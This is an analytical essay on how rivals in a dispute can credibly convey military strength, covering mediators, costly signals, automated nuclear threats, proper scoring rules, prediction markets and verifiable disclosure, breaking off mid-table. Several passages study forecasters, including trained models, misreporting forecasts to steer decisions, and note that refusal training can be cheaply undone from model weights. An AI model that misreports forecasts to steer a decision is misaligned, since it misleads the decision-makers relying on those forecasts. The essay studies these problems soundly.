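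No negotiating procedure can guarantee that the two sides will believe a forecast. Kydd compares two attempts to persuade a government that its enemy would fight. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to tell Argentina's leader, General Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would go to war. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In June 1999, during NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo, Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to see the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic. According to a Russian source, the Russians told Milosevic to take the threat of a ground attack seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Kydd argues that Haig sympathized with Britain and so would have given the same warning even if he had thought it false, whereas Russia sympathized with Serbia and would not have wanted it to concede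 needlessly.

Kydd shows that even a neutral mediator has the same credibility problem as Haig if the mediator cares only about peace. His model concerns resolve, but the same reasoning applies to strength. In the two-type example, suppose a mediator has evidence about B's type that is right 90 percent of the time. If the evidence points to weakness and the mediator tells A so, A makes the low offer, and there is a 10 percent chance that B is strong and fights. If the mediator instead tells A that B is strong, A makes the generous offer and there is no war. A mediator who wants only peace will therefore always say that B is strong, so A will ignore the advice.

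If the mediator also cares about how much A gets, it has a reason to report weakness honestly, because doing so raises A's expected share of the prize from 0.30 to 0.66. That gain can outweigh the 10 percent risk of war. With these numbers, the mediator will be honest about weakness if it values the whole prize going to A at more than about 0.28 times what it would lose from a war. Above 22.5 times that loss, it will call B weak even when the evidence points to strength, because it would rather risk war than see A concede. Between these limits, A can believe both reports, and the chance of war falls from 50 percent to 5 percent.

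The historical evidence for Kydd's argument is weaker than its logic. He acknowledges a rival account of the Kosovo case, in which Russia no longer shared Milosevic's aims and the threat of invasion was unimportant. He also cites research by Christopher Gelpi on crises between 1918 and 1988, which found that a state challenging the status quo did worse when the mediator was its ally. We would expect this if states listen to mediators who are on their side. But Kydd notes that many of those mediators were great powers that could have used rewards and threats on their allies.

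Suitable mediators may also be hard to find, because A has to trust the mediator's sympathies and the mediator has to know something about B that A does not. Haig could judge British intentions well because he had worked with British officials for years, but that work had also made him sympathetic to Britain, which led Argentina to doubt him.

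## Signals that a weaker side would not send

A strong side that cannot find a mediator its rival trusts may still be able to show its strength through its actions. A *costly signal* is an action that is informative because a weaker or less resolved sender would not find it worth taking. According to Fearon, governments can send such signals by building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliance treaties, supporting troops in another country, or making statements that would lose leaders support at home if they proved false.

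Expense alone does not make an action informative. Slantchev (2014) gives the example of a car warranty in *National Security Strategy*. A manufacturer whose cars rarely break down can offer ten years of free repairs at little cost, while a manufacturer of bad cars would lose money on the same promise. Buyers can learn from the warranty because of this difference in cost.

### How much the signal has to cost

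A signal separates strong senders from weak ones when only strong senders gain by sending it. In the two-type example, winning the generous offer is worth 0.1 to strong B and 0.4 to weak B. Strong B will therefore give up at most 0.1 to send a signal that A believes, but weak B will send it too unless doing so means giving up at least 0.4.

A signal with the same cost for both types cannot meet both conditions. If sending it makes the generous offer somewhat more likely, weak B gains four times as much from that as strong B does. Weak B therefore finds the signal worth sending whenever strong B does, so A learns nothing from seeing it.

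The signal must therefore reduce a weak side's payoff by at least four times as much as a strong side's. Slantchev gives a similar example in which a challenger gains 10 if the defender gives in. Escalating the crisis lowers a tough challenger's payoff by 5 and a weak one's by 11. A weak challenger would lose by escalating even if the defender were certain to give in, so only tough challengers escalate, the defender gives in to them, and nobody fights.

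A smaller difference in cost can still make war less likely. Suppose that a military exercise costs strong B 0.02 and weak B 0.2. In equilibrium, every strong B holds the exercise, and so does one weak B in four. When A sees the exercise, it is 80 percent sure that B is strong. That leaves A indifferent between its two offers, and it makes the generous one half the time. The chance of war falls from 50 to 25 percent. Slantchev finds the same pattern when he lowers the weak challenger's cost from 11 to 7. Some weak challengers now bluff, but war is less than a third as likely as it would be if escalating cost nothing.

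### Signals that work by risking war

A risk of war hurts a weak side more than a strong one, because the weak side expects to do worse in the fighting. Suppose that B signals by moving troops to the border, which starts a war by accident with probability r. Otherwise, A believes the signal and makes the generous offer. As with a spoken claim of strength, weak B will stop bluffing only if r is at least 0.8. Strong B would still signal at r = 0.8, because it would get 0.62 on average instead of 0.6. The signal is then fully informative, but it leads to war four times in five. The overall chance of war still falls from 50 to 40 percent, because without the signal A would make an offer that strong B would refuse.

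A milder risk would not lower the chance of war. If r were 0.5, one weak B in four would bluff. When there was no accident, A would make the generous offer only a quarter of the time. The overall chance of war, from accidents and refused offers combined, would still be 50 percent.

Fearon warns that a costly signal may even increase the risk of war. In this example, it can do so when A would have made the generous offer anyway. Suppose nine rivals in ten are strong. Without signals, A makes everyone the generous offer and there are no wars. But if A comes to expect strong rivals to move troops, and treats any that do not as weak, every strong B has to run the risk, and war breaks out in 72 percent of disputes.

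The danger of war grows when attacking first brings a military advantage, because each side then needs a better settlement to be willing to wait. Fearon argues that European leaders in 1914 saw large advantages in striking first, which left few settlements that both sides would keep. Relatively few costly signals were therefore enough to commit Germany, Austria and Russia to war.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

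*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders *sink costs* when they spend money up front that they cannot recover, whatever happens next. They *tie their hands* when they expose themselves to a penalty for backing down later, for example by making a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking. Political scientists call that penalty an *audience cost*.

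In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff by sending either kind of signal and then giving way when a rival challenges them. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands creates a greater risk of war.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two more kinds of costly signal by asking when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later.

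| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does it depend on later conduct? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | now | no | building a military base in an ally's territory |
| Installment | later | no | maintaining that base |
| Tied hands | later | yes, the sender pays only if it backs down | a public promise to fight |
| Reducible | now | yes, the sender recovers some of the cost if it follows through | bomb shelters, which reduce losses if war comes |

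In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost made a signal more credible when they were high, but only reducible costs did so when they were low.

Real signals often combine these costs. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilization costs money whatever happens and also raises the chance of winning a war, which makes fighting more attractive than backing down. In his model, unlike Fearon's, bluffing is possible. Mobilization also complicates an exchange of forecasts because it changes the win probability the two sides are trying to estimate. If B falsely claims a 70 percent chance of winning and then mobilizes, its actual chance may move closer to 70 percent.

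### Why these signals suit resolve better than strength

Sunk costs can show how much a government values something. Suppose a government holds a province and can spend money to deter an attack. It has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost it $20. If it values the province at $200, a war is worth $80 to it and deterrence is worth $200, so it gains $120 by deterring the attack. If it values the province at only $30, it would give up the province rather than fight, so it gains $30 by deterring the attack. Only a government that places the higher value on the province would pay a flat cost between $30 and $120 to deter the attack.

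Now suppose that both governments value the province at $100, but one would win a war 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent. A war is worth $50 to the strong government and $10 to the weak one, so deterrence gains them $50 and $90 respectively. The strong government will therefore pay less to avoid a war, and sunk costs cannot show that it is strong. They fail for the same reason if the governments differ only in how much they would suffer in a war. Sunk costs can still reveal resolve that comes from caring more about the prize.

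Tying hands shows that a side will fight, not that it would win. In the two-type example, suppose B can publicly vow to fight unless it gets 0.7, and breaking the vow would reduce its payoff by more than 0.1. A weak B that has made the vow would then rather fight than accept 0.3.

In one equilibrium, every strong B and a third of weak Bs make the vow. A still makes the low offer 80 percent of the time, because a war against a weak B would be worth 0.6 to A, twice what it keeps after making the generous offer. The chance of war rises from 50 to 53 percent. The weak Bs that make the vow do fight when A challenges them, so they are honest about their resolve and are not bluffing in Fearon's sense, but their vows are misleading about their strength.

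If A were unsure only about B's resolve, A could learn what it needs from the vow. It would know that B will fight rather than accept less than a certain share, and could compare that share with a war whose odds it already knows.

### Demonstrations of strength

The most direct way to prove strength is to do something a weak side cannot. Slantchev mentions in his lecture notes, without a source, that Israeli aircraft dropped paint bombs on Egypt's Aswan Dam during the 1973 war. An air force that could not reach the dam could not have sent that signal. The Confederate guns at Munfordville were convincing for the same reason.

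Slantchev considers such demonstrations rare, because a state that reveals an ability without using it in war gives its opponent a chance to find a counter. The two-type example gives a rough limit on how much a strong side will reveal. Suppose B displays a new weapon and A finds a defence that lowers B's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.7 − d. A now knows that B is strong and offers it a share equal to its reduced chance. If B had kept the weapon secret, A would have made the low offer and B would have fought a war worth 0.6 to it. B therefore gains from the display only if d is less than 0.1, its cost of fighting.

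The less harm a war would do to B, the less B can reveal without losing more than it gains. How much it can reveal also depends on what makes it strong. A large army is still large after the enemy has counted it, but a plan for a surprise attack, like Japan's in 1904, may be worth little once the enemy knows it. Knowledge of a flaw in a rival's radar software would be even harder to reveal, since the rival could then fix the flaw.

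A state that cannot safely demonstrate its strength may go to war to prove it. Fearon suggests that a rising state may seek a conflict to show that it is more powerful than others realize, and that a state others think is declining may fight to show that it is not. Strength is hard to fake in a war, but fighting destroys much of what the two sides could have saved by settling.

### What an AI agent or its owner can stake

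An AI agent that negotiates for a government has no money, territory or career to lose. The government can quickly copy it, replace it or change its instructions. Any serious loss must therefore fall on the agent's *principal*, the government or company it acts for. The principal might put up a deposit it would lose if it broke its word, make a public commitment, or hand a decision to a system it cannot easily overrule.

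Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine such commitments in a dispute over intentions. They imagine that the United States is about to obtain AI powerful enough to give it lasting dominance over its rivals, though they doubt that this is technically possible. A rival that fears for its survival might attack first. The United States wants to show that it would not threaten the rival's survival, but the rival does not know whether the United States is restrained or aggressive.

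Sunk costs cannot distinguish aggressive governments from restrained ones in their model. An aggressive government has even more reason to avoid an early war, because it expects to dominate its rival later. It will therefore make any sacrifice that a restrained government would make. Signals of strength have the same problem, because the type that should stay silent has the most to gain from sending them.

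Tying hands can work without revealing the government's type, because even an aggressive government will hold back if the penalty for exploiting the advantage is at least as large as the gain. But the penalty would have to be enormous. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit, and other states might have no way to punish a country that already dominated them.

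A government's intentions can also change after it has sent the signal. In the model, a rival attacks if the chance that a restrained government will turn aggressive exceeds what the rival would lose from war divided by what it would lose under domination. If domination would be ten times as bad as war, a chance above 10 percent is enough. New leaders can cause such a change, and an AI agent's principal can cause one even faster. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. A rival would need proof that nobody had altered the model since its principal made the promise.

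Deposits avoid some of these problems because they do not depend on voters or on reputation. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely. If it broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy them. Such an arrangement would still leave several difficulties:

- If the deposit has a return date, an aggressive government can wait until then before it attacks.
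- A sum that seems large today might be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made far richer.
- The government might be able to recover the deposit by force, though it would have to strike the host and its rival at the same time.

A deposit also needs some event that triggers its loss. For a promise of restraint, that event is an attack. No event would expose a successful bluff about strength as clearly, so a deposit against B's forecast would have to depend on other evidence of B's strength, or on the outcome of the war that the exchange was supposed to prevent.

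### Giving up options

A government can also give up an option instead of making it less attractive. Patell and Guest call this a *foreclosure guarantee*. One version would use AI systems that lack certain dangerous abilities or reliably refuse to use them. Another would use weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. If the guarantee worked and the rival could check it, the government's intentions would no longer matter.

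Both conditions are hard to meet. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and the rival would have to rule out secret systems as well as inspect the known ones. An AI system with no obviously threatening abilities might still contribute to research that leads to new weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits. Weapons that respond only to an attack would need to recognize one, and either side might try to fool them. A simpler limit, such as making a missile disable itself in a particular country's airspace, might be easier to verify. Patell and Guest acknowledge that the more ambitious ideas are far outside current national security policy.

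Foreclosure could bring two conflict forecasts closer together, although it would not prove that a government was strong and might weaken it. If two governments disagree about the odds mainly because one has a secret weapon that the other cannot assess, removing that weapon leaves them with less to disagree about. But the weapon's owner would have to accept worse terms, so it would need something in return.

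### Automated nuclear threats

Delegating a decision to a machine can commit a government more firmly than a promise. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a partly automated system of this kind, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. Once someone switched it on, it looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and checked whether it could still communicate with the country's leaders. If it detected an explosion and could not reach them, it gave an officer in a bunker the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

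In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether a fully automated system would make a nuclear threat more credible. A leader may decide at the last moment that a nuclear attack would be suicidal, but a computer will launch one unless somebody has programmed it to weigh the consequences. In their survey experiments, British participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to attack Russian forces with missiles or strike aircraft.

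Participants first read a version of the story in which the warning did not mention nuclear weapons, then one in which Putin explicitly threatened to use at least one. In the explicit version, some participants read that Putin would make the final decision, and others that an AI system would launch automatically if it detected a NATO attack. Of the 800 members of the public in the first study, 35 percent thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the vague warning, and 56 percent thought so after an explicit threat.

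Automation made the explicit threat still more credible. Participants put the chance of a nuclear attack about 12 percentage points higher if a computer would decide. With automation, 20 percent strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 11 percent without it. A second study of about 1,060 people left out the statement that a computer would have the final say. Automation again increased credibility, but its effect on willingness to defy the threat was no longer statistically significant.

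The third study surveyed 117 Members of Parliament, who read both kinds of explicit threat in random order.

| Average response from MPs | Vague warning | Explicit threat, Putin decides | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO defies it | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Reluctance to defy the threat, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

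The MPs did not find the automated threat significantly more credible than the one that left the decision to Putin, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when a machine was involved, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. They may also have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would give them a better excuse for backing down.

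These results probably overstate what automation could achieve in a real crisis. Participants read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on. A real government would have to convince its rival that the system existed, was active and could not be overridden. The experiments also concern resolve. An automated launch system may persuade a rival that an attack will follow, but it is no evidence of who would win a conventional war in Estonia.

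### Stronger commitments and more threats

Being able to commit credibly can also encourage governments to make threats they would otherwise avoid. Suppose a government gains 0.3 if its threat succeeds, loses 0.2 if it backs down and loses 0.3 if it goes to war. If it cannot commit to fighting, it backs down when its rival resists. With a rival that gives in 30 percent of the time, it would lose 0.05 per threat on average, so it makes none. If an automated system commits it to fighting and this raises the rival's rate of giving in to 60 percent, it gains 0.06 per threat on average. The government now has reason to make threats, and four in ten of them lead to war.

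The danger is greater if both sides can commit themselves. If A and B each irrevocably vow to fight unless they get 0.7 of the prize, no division can satisfy both. Each would want to vow first and make sure the other knew, which would leave little time to exchange or check forecasts.

Schwartz and Horowitz likewise conclude that nuclear powers may have an incentive to automate launch decisions, although they advise against it. Some of their other findings would count against making such threats. Members of the public who read an explicit nuclear threat saw Russia as more dangerous, became more willing to increase military spending and were less likely to support nuclear disarmament. They also thought accidental nuclear use was more likely when the launch system was automated. However, a government that wants concessions now may care little about its rival's future military budget, and fear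 of an accident may help the threat succeed.

Commitments to restraint carry a related risk. Patell and Guest warn that if the United States could bind itself credibly, its adversaries might try to coerce it into making particular commitments. A state that plainly cannot bind itself faces less of this pressure because its promises would carry little weight. They recommend developing mechanisms that suit only reasonable demands, such as respect for other countries' sovereignty. That would favour weapons that cannot fire first over systems that launch automatically when a rival crosses a line, because a government could use automatic launch to back almost any demand.

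## Scores and bets that reward accurate forecasts

Rivals could also tie payments to their forecasts. Each side states a probability, and a formula later sets a payment based on that probability and the actual outcome. The formula is a *proper scoring rule* if a forecaster who cares only about the payment does best by reporting its true estimate.

A common example is the quadratic score, also known as the Brier score. It charges the forecaster the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a forecaster believes that B has a 70 percent chance of winning a war. If it reports 70 percent, it expects to lose 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it reports 90 percent or 50 percent, it expects to lose 0.25. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative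 Predictions*, give the general formula. A forecaster whose true estimate is p and who reports q expects a penalty of

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is zero only when the forecaster reports p. The second term reflects the event's uncertainty, which no report can change.

### What an outside stake does to the report

This reasoning assumes that the forecaster does not care how anyone uses the forecast. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who will move a ceremony from the park to a rented banquet hall if rain is likely. A weather forecaster related to the hall's owner has a reason to predict rain.

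A simple illustration shows how much a stake in a settlement can distort a forecast. Suppose each unit that B adds to its reported win probability q raises its settlement by g. War breaks out with a fixed probability w, whatever B reports. After a war, B pays a quadratic penalty of size b, and if there is no war it pays nothing. Its expected payoff from the report is

(1 − w)gq − wb[(q − p)² + p(1 − p)].

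Raising q brings B an extra (1 − w)g per unit in the settlement and costs it an extra 2wb(q − p) per unit in expected penalties. B gains by exaggerating until the two are equal, so its best report is

q = p + g(1 − w)/(2bw).

Suppose the prize is worth 1 and g is 1, so moving the report from 0 to 100 percent would win B the whole prize.

| Chance of war | Exaggeration if b = 10 | Size of b that limits exaggeration to 0.05 |
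|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.45 | 90 |
| 1% | B reports 100% whatever the truth | 990 |

If war is unlikely, the penalty for a completely wrong forecast has to be many times the value of the prize.

A listener who knew g, b and w could subtract the exaggeration. B would not respond by exaggerating more, as the general would in the game based on Crawford and Sobel, because the correction does not change how much B gains or loses from each extra unit of exaggeration. But no report can exceed 100 percent. When the chance of war is 10 percent and b is 10, every B whose true chance is 55 percent or more reports 100 percent, so the listener cannot tell them apart.

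### Forecasts that never face a test

The illustration makes the score look more useful than it is, because it treats the chance of war as fixed. A forecast of who would win a war can be tested only if the war happens, and a successful bluff prevents the war.

In the two-type example, weak B never fights, so it can claim a 70 percent chance of winning without being penalized, however large b is. Strong B truthfully reports 70 percent and fights when A makes the low offer, so only it faces a penalty, which averages 0.21b. If b is more than about 1.4, this expected penalty outweighs what strong B gains by fighting, and it accepts the low offer. The score then prevents war by penalizing an honest side for fighting. A flat payment to B after any war could offset the penalty, but too large a payment would give B a reason to fight.

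A forecaster can benefit from lying when its forecasts influence which action is taken, because forecasts about the other actions are never tested. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecaster that finds traffic on Route A hard to predict. If it falsely warns of a terrible jam there, every driver may take Route B, which is easier to predict. The forecaster then earns a good score for Route B, and nobody finds out that it was wrong about Route A. If the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule can make honesty about the other actions strictly better than lying. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) points out that a decision-maker who takes only one action also cannot tell whether they missed important information about the others.

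One known solution is to choose the action at random, giving every action some chance, and to raise the stakes for unlikely actions in proportion. For two governments, this would mean agreeing on a settlement and then holding a lottery that occasionally sent them to war anyway. If the chance of war were 1 in 100, the penalty would have to be 100 times as large. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) write in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* that even in ordinary business decisions, such small probabilities make rewards erratic and expose the decision-maker to large losses.

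### How large the payments must be

If the decision-maker knows exactly what the forecaster has at stake, it can offset that stake with a payment. Boutilier calls this a *compensation rule*. In the two-type example, weak B gives up 0.4 by admitting weakness, so A would have to pay it 0.4 on top of the low offer of 0.3. The total, 0.7, equals the generous offer, so A would gain nothing from the honest answer. If A knows B's stake only roughly, Boutilier's method limits how far B will misreport but cannot guarantee honesty.

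Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, studied what a decision-maker with a limited budget can achieve without knowing the experts' stakes in the decision. In their example, a city consults experts on the risk of a severe flood before deciding how much to spend on barriers, and some of the experts would gain or lose from the construction. They proved that when experts have such stakes, no finite budget can rule out manipulation unless the city ignores the experts. A small lie costs an expert almost nothing under a proper scoring rule. With a quadratic penalty of size 10, exaggerating by 0.01 costs only 0.001, while the gain from the lie is proportional to its size.

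When the stakes are small, the distortion in the city's decision is at least a constant multiple of the experts' total stake divided by the budget, so halving that minimum requires doubling the budget. If the decision jumps at some threshold, as A's offer jumps from 0.3 to 0.7, some distortion remains however much the decision-maker spends.

Bribes are easier to counter than experts' own stakes in the decision, because a briber will stop paying once bribes cost more than they bring in. Suppose the city will spend between $30 million and $130 million, in proportion to the experts' average forecast, and a construction company earns 5 percent of the spending. Wüthrich and colleagues calculate that a budget of $100 million is enough to prevent bribery if the city consults one expert. The required budget falls to $5 million with 20 experts and $1 million with 100, because each expert then has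 less influence over the decision.

A government in a dispute is like a single expert with a stake in the outcome. It wants the prize for itself, so there is no briber to outbid. A also cannot dilute the government's influence by asking a hundred other experts, because they don't know its secrets. Another difference is that the flood forecasts get tested whatever the city builds.

### Prediction markets

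A prediction market lets many people bet on an event, and its price serves as the forecast. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018) describes a common design in which each trader replaces the market's current probability with a new one. When the outcome is known, the trader receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one. Traders therefore expect to profit by moving the price towards the truth and to lose money by moving it away.

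A government might accept a loss on misleading bets in return for a better settlement. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested how long the effect of manipulating a price lasts. In 817 markets on the platform Manifold, they randomly pushed the price up by five percentage points, pushed it down by five, or left it alone. Other traders reversed part of the change, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Markets were harder to manipulate when they had more traders or when their question also appeared on another platform. A market on a secret military balance would probably have few informed traders, and Rasooly and Rozzi note that public probability estimates for conflicts are hard to find outside prediction markets.

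A market on who would win a war also has to cancel its bets if there is no war. Suppose B pushes the price of its own victory from 30 to 70 percent, which persuades A to make the generous offer and avoids a war. The market then returns everyone's money, and the manipulation has cost B almost nothing. Better-informed traders also have little reason to correct the price. If the chance of war is 10 percent, betting against this 40-point error brings an expected profit of only 4 cents on a contract that pays $1.

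Chen, Gao and colleagues (2011), in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, found that when everyone knows a trader has an outside stake, there is often an equilibrium in which that trader makes a costly trade to earn the others' trust, and the price ends up reflecting everybody's information. This breaks down if the stake is large enough and the others are unsure whether it exists. A knows that B has a stake in the dispute, but may not know which trades are B's. B also earns little trust from a trade that the market later refunds.

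Traders may also influence the event itself. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) models two people who bet on an outcome and then vote on it. Once the first bettor moves the price above 50 percent, she votes for the outcome she bet on, whatever the second does. In some equilibria, the two collude and split the profit. Governments have far more control over a war than a voter has over an election.

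Even traders with no outside stake may prefer to delay revealing what they know. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, treat an exchange of estimates as a market in which each trader earns more when its announcement adds more to what is already public. When the traders' private information is independent, as the two sides' strengths are in the examples above, each trader earns most by revealing it as late as possible.

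### Why rivals cannot grade each other

When nobody will ever observe the truth, some methods compare each report with other people's reports. *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) presents one for product reviews, pollution readings and similar data. A diner who had a good meal should expect other diners at the same restaurant to have had one too, so a payment for matching their reviews encourages an honest review. The method assumes that participants observe the same thing, start with the same beliefs and do not collude, and honesty is the best strategy only if the others are also honest.

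Two rivals fail most of these conditions. Only B observes its own strength. A's estimate before they talk is the same whether B is weak or strong, so comparing B's report with that estimate would not show whether B is telling the truth. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) proposes scoring traders against a reference agent, which must likewise have enough relevant information of its own to keep the traders' incentive to lie small.

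Waiting until A has heard B's report makes the problem worse. If B falsely claims 70 percent and A believes it, A's new estimate is also 70 percent, so B's lie earns a perfect score. If A knew that its own figure would determine B's payment, A could also misstate that figure to make B pay.

### Testing parts of a forecast

A side's chance of winning a war depends partly on things that can become known in peacetime, such as how often its missiles hit their targets or how quickly it can mobilize. Wang and Pfeiffer propose scoring forecasts against a *proxy*, something that the decision-maker can verify and that is correlated with what it wants to know. The proxy can be observed whatever the decision-maker does, so a bluff is always tested. If B's settlement depended on a claim of this kind just as it did on q in the illustration, a penalty of size 10 would keep the exaggeration to 0.05 or less,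 however likely war was.

B could also stake a deposit on a test of its air defences. Suppose they hit 80 percent of their targets if B is strong and 50 percent if B is weak. B loses the deposit if they hit fewer than 14 of 20 test targets, or if B refuses the test. Strong B would lose the deposit about 9 percent of the time and weak B about 94 percent. As a share of the prize's value, the generous offer is worth an extra 0.1 to strong B and 0.4 to weak B, so any deposit between about 0.43 and 1.15 would attract only strong B. A deposit of half the prize's value would be enough, and A would learn B's type from whether B stakes it.

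This works only if good air defences reliably indicate overall strength. A weak government may have one excellent system, and it would offer to test that one. A would also learn something about how the system works. A strong government that wanted to look weak could decline to stake anything, or fail on purpose if the deposit was small.

Both sides would have reason to interfere with the result. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) models a trader who pushes the price of an asset across the level that decides a bet, and finds that this is most profitable when it can still change the result. In the air-defence test, both sides would be most tempted when the score was close to 14. B might arrange easy targets, and A might try to jam the radar, especially if A stood to receive the deposit.

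Raising the deposit would not solve this problem. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) shows that advisers stay honest if lying would reduce their expected payment by more than their outside stake plus an allowance for flawed grading. The allowance is twice the largest possible change in the payment, multiplied by how far the adviser's influence or the evaluator's bias can shift the grading. Larger payments can outweigh the outside stake, but they increase the allowance in the same proportion. The rivals would therefore need a neutral party to choose the targets and count the hits.

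### Forecasters with no stake in the dispute

The two sides could instead pay outsiders to forecast the war. In the illustration, a forecaster with no stake in the settlement (g = 0) does best by reporting its true estimate if there is some chance that it will face the penalty. This holds however unlikely war is.

However, if the outsider's report can affect whether war breaks out, the penalty gives the outsider a stake in peace, because it avoids the penalty if peace holds. It would therefore always call B strong, like Kydd's mediator who cares only about peace, and A would ignore the report.

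Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, removes forecasters' motive to steer the decision-maker towards a particular action. The scheme hires at least two forecasters and pays each according to how much better it scored than the others, so one forecaster's gain is another's loss and steering cannot benefit them all. Hudson proved that in equilibrium the decision-maker then learns which action is best, provided that the forecasters all know the same facts and care only about their scores. In a small simulated environment, training models on such scores could also eliminate manipulation they had learned earlier. The basic scheme still gives forecasters only a weak incentive to be accurate about actions nobody takes. Hudson's stronger version chooses an action on which the forecasts disagree whenever there is one. In a dispute, that could mean going to war to test the forecasts.

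B might also try to bribe the outsiders. A large panel would make this expensive, as in the flood example, but the payments for accurate forecasts would have to be about ten times as large if only one forecast in ten were ever tested.

Neutral forecasters could still correct errors that do not come from secrets, such as wishful thinking or a poor grasp of how modern wars unfold. But in the two-type example, an honest panel without access to B's secrets would only repeat A's estimate of 50 percent, so A would still make the low offer and strong B would still fight.

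## Evidence the other side can check, and disclosure with conditions

Outside forecasters cannot judge B's strength without knowing its secrets, but B could show them to A. *Verifiable disclosure* means revealing private information in a form that nobody can fake, although its owner can withhold it. The Confederates at Munfordville did this when they let the Union commander count their guns.

If proof were free and harmless, it would prevent every war in the two-type example. Strong B would prove its strength to get the generous offer. A would conclude that any B that gave no proof was weak and make the low offer, which weak B would accept.

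### How silence becomes a sign of weakness

With more than two types, the same reasoning applies to each type in turn, starting with the strongest. Suppose B's chance of winning is equally likely to be 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 percent, and A gives B a share equal to its best estimate of that chance. If no type offers proof, A estimates 50 percent, so the strongest type does better by proving that its chance is 70 percent. Once A expects this, it lowers its estimate for a silent B to 45 percent, and the 60 percent type does better by offering proof too.

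| Types that prove their strength | A's estimate if B stays silent | Strongest type still silent |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 45% | 60% |
| 60% and above | 40% | 50% |
| 50% and above | 35% | 40% |
| 40% and above | 30% | 30% |

Economists call this process *unraveling*. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each described it in 1981. By the end, A knows B's strength even if B is the weakest type and has proved nothing. Vague evidence does not help B either. If B proves only that its chance of winning is at least 50 percent, A should assume it is exactly 50 percent, because a stronger B would have proved more.

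The argument requires a listener who can respond to small differences. Titova and Zhang (2025) point out in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* that a high-quality seller may not mind being mistaken for a slightly worse one if the buyer can only choose whether to buy. The same can happen when A can offer only 0.3 or 0.7. If nine rivals in ten are strong, A offers every rival 0.7, so strong B need not prove its strength and weak B gets the same offer without revealing its weakness.

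Unraveling can also stop partway if B loses something by offering proof. Suppose it loses 0.12, perhaps because a demonstration uses up scarce missiles. The two strongest types still offer proof. The 50 percent type would be left with 0.38 if it offered proof but gets 0.40 by staying silent, so it stays silent along with the two weaker types, and A cannot tell the three apart.

Another obstacle, which the accounting scholar Ronald Dye identified in 1985, is that the listener may not know whether the speaker has any proof to offer. Suppose half the Bs of each type have no proof. Those that have it disclose it if their chance of winning is 50 percent or more, and A estimates about 46 percent for any B that stays silent. A 40 percent type with proof therefore does better by staying silent, while a 70 percent type without proof gets far less than its strength would justify. This doubt often arises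 over military strength, because a government can display its tanks but may be unable to prove that its officers are competent or that its allies will keep their promises.

B may also want to keep A uninformed because A would use the truth to drive a harder bargain. In the two-type example, strong B gains from proving its strength only because A cannot offer anything between 0.3 and 0.7. If A could offer any share, it would offer a B of proven strength just 0.6, which is what fighting is worth to B, so strong B would gain nothing from the proof. Weak B has even more reason to keep A uninformed. When nine rivals in ten are strong, an uninformed A offers everyone 0.6, but it would offer only 0.2 to a B it knew to be weak. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses senders who prefer an uninformed listener for reasons like these. In some equilibria, such a sender does worse than it would with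 no evidence to disclose.

### When the ability to prove strength does harm

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who does not know the defender's strength chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack. An AI system that acts in the defender's interest can tell whether the defender is strong or weak, and can choose to publish proof.

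| | Major attack | Minor attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a strong defender | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Payoff to its attacker | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| Payoff to a weak defender | −10 | 2 | 3 |
| Payoff to its attacker | 3 | 2 | 0 |

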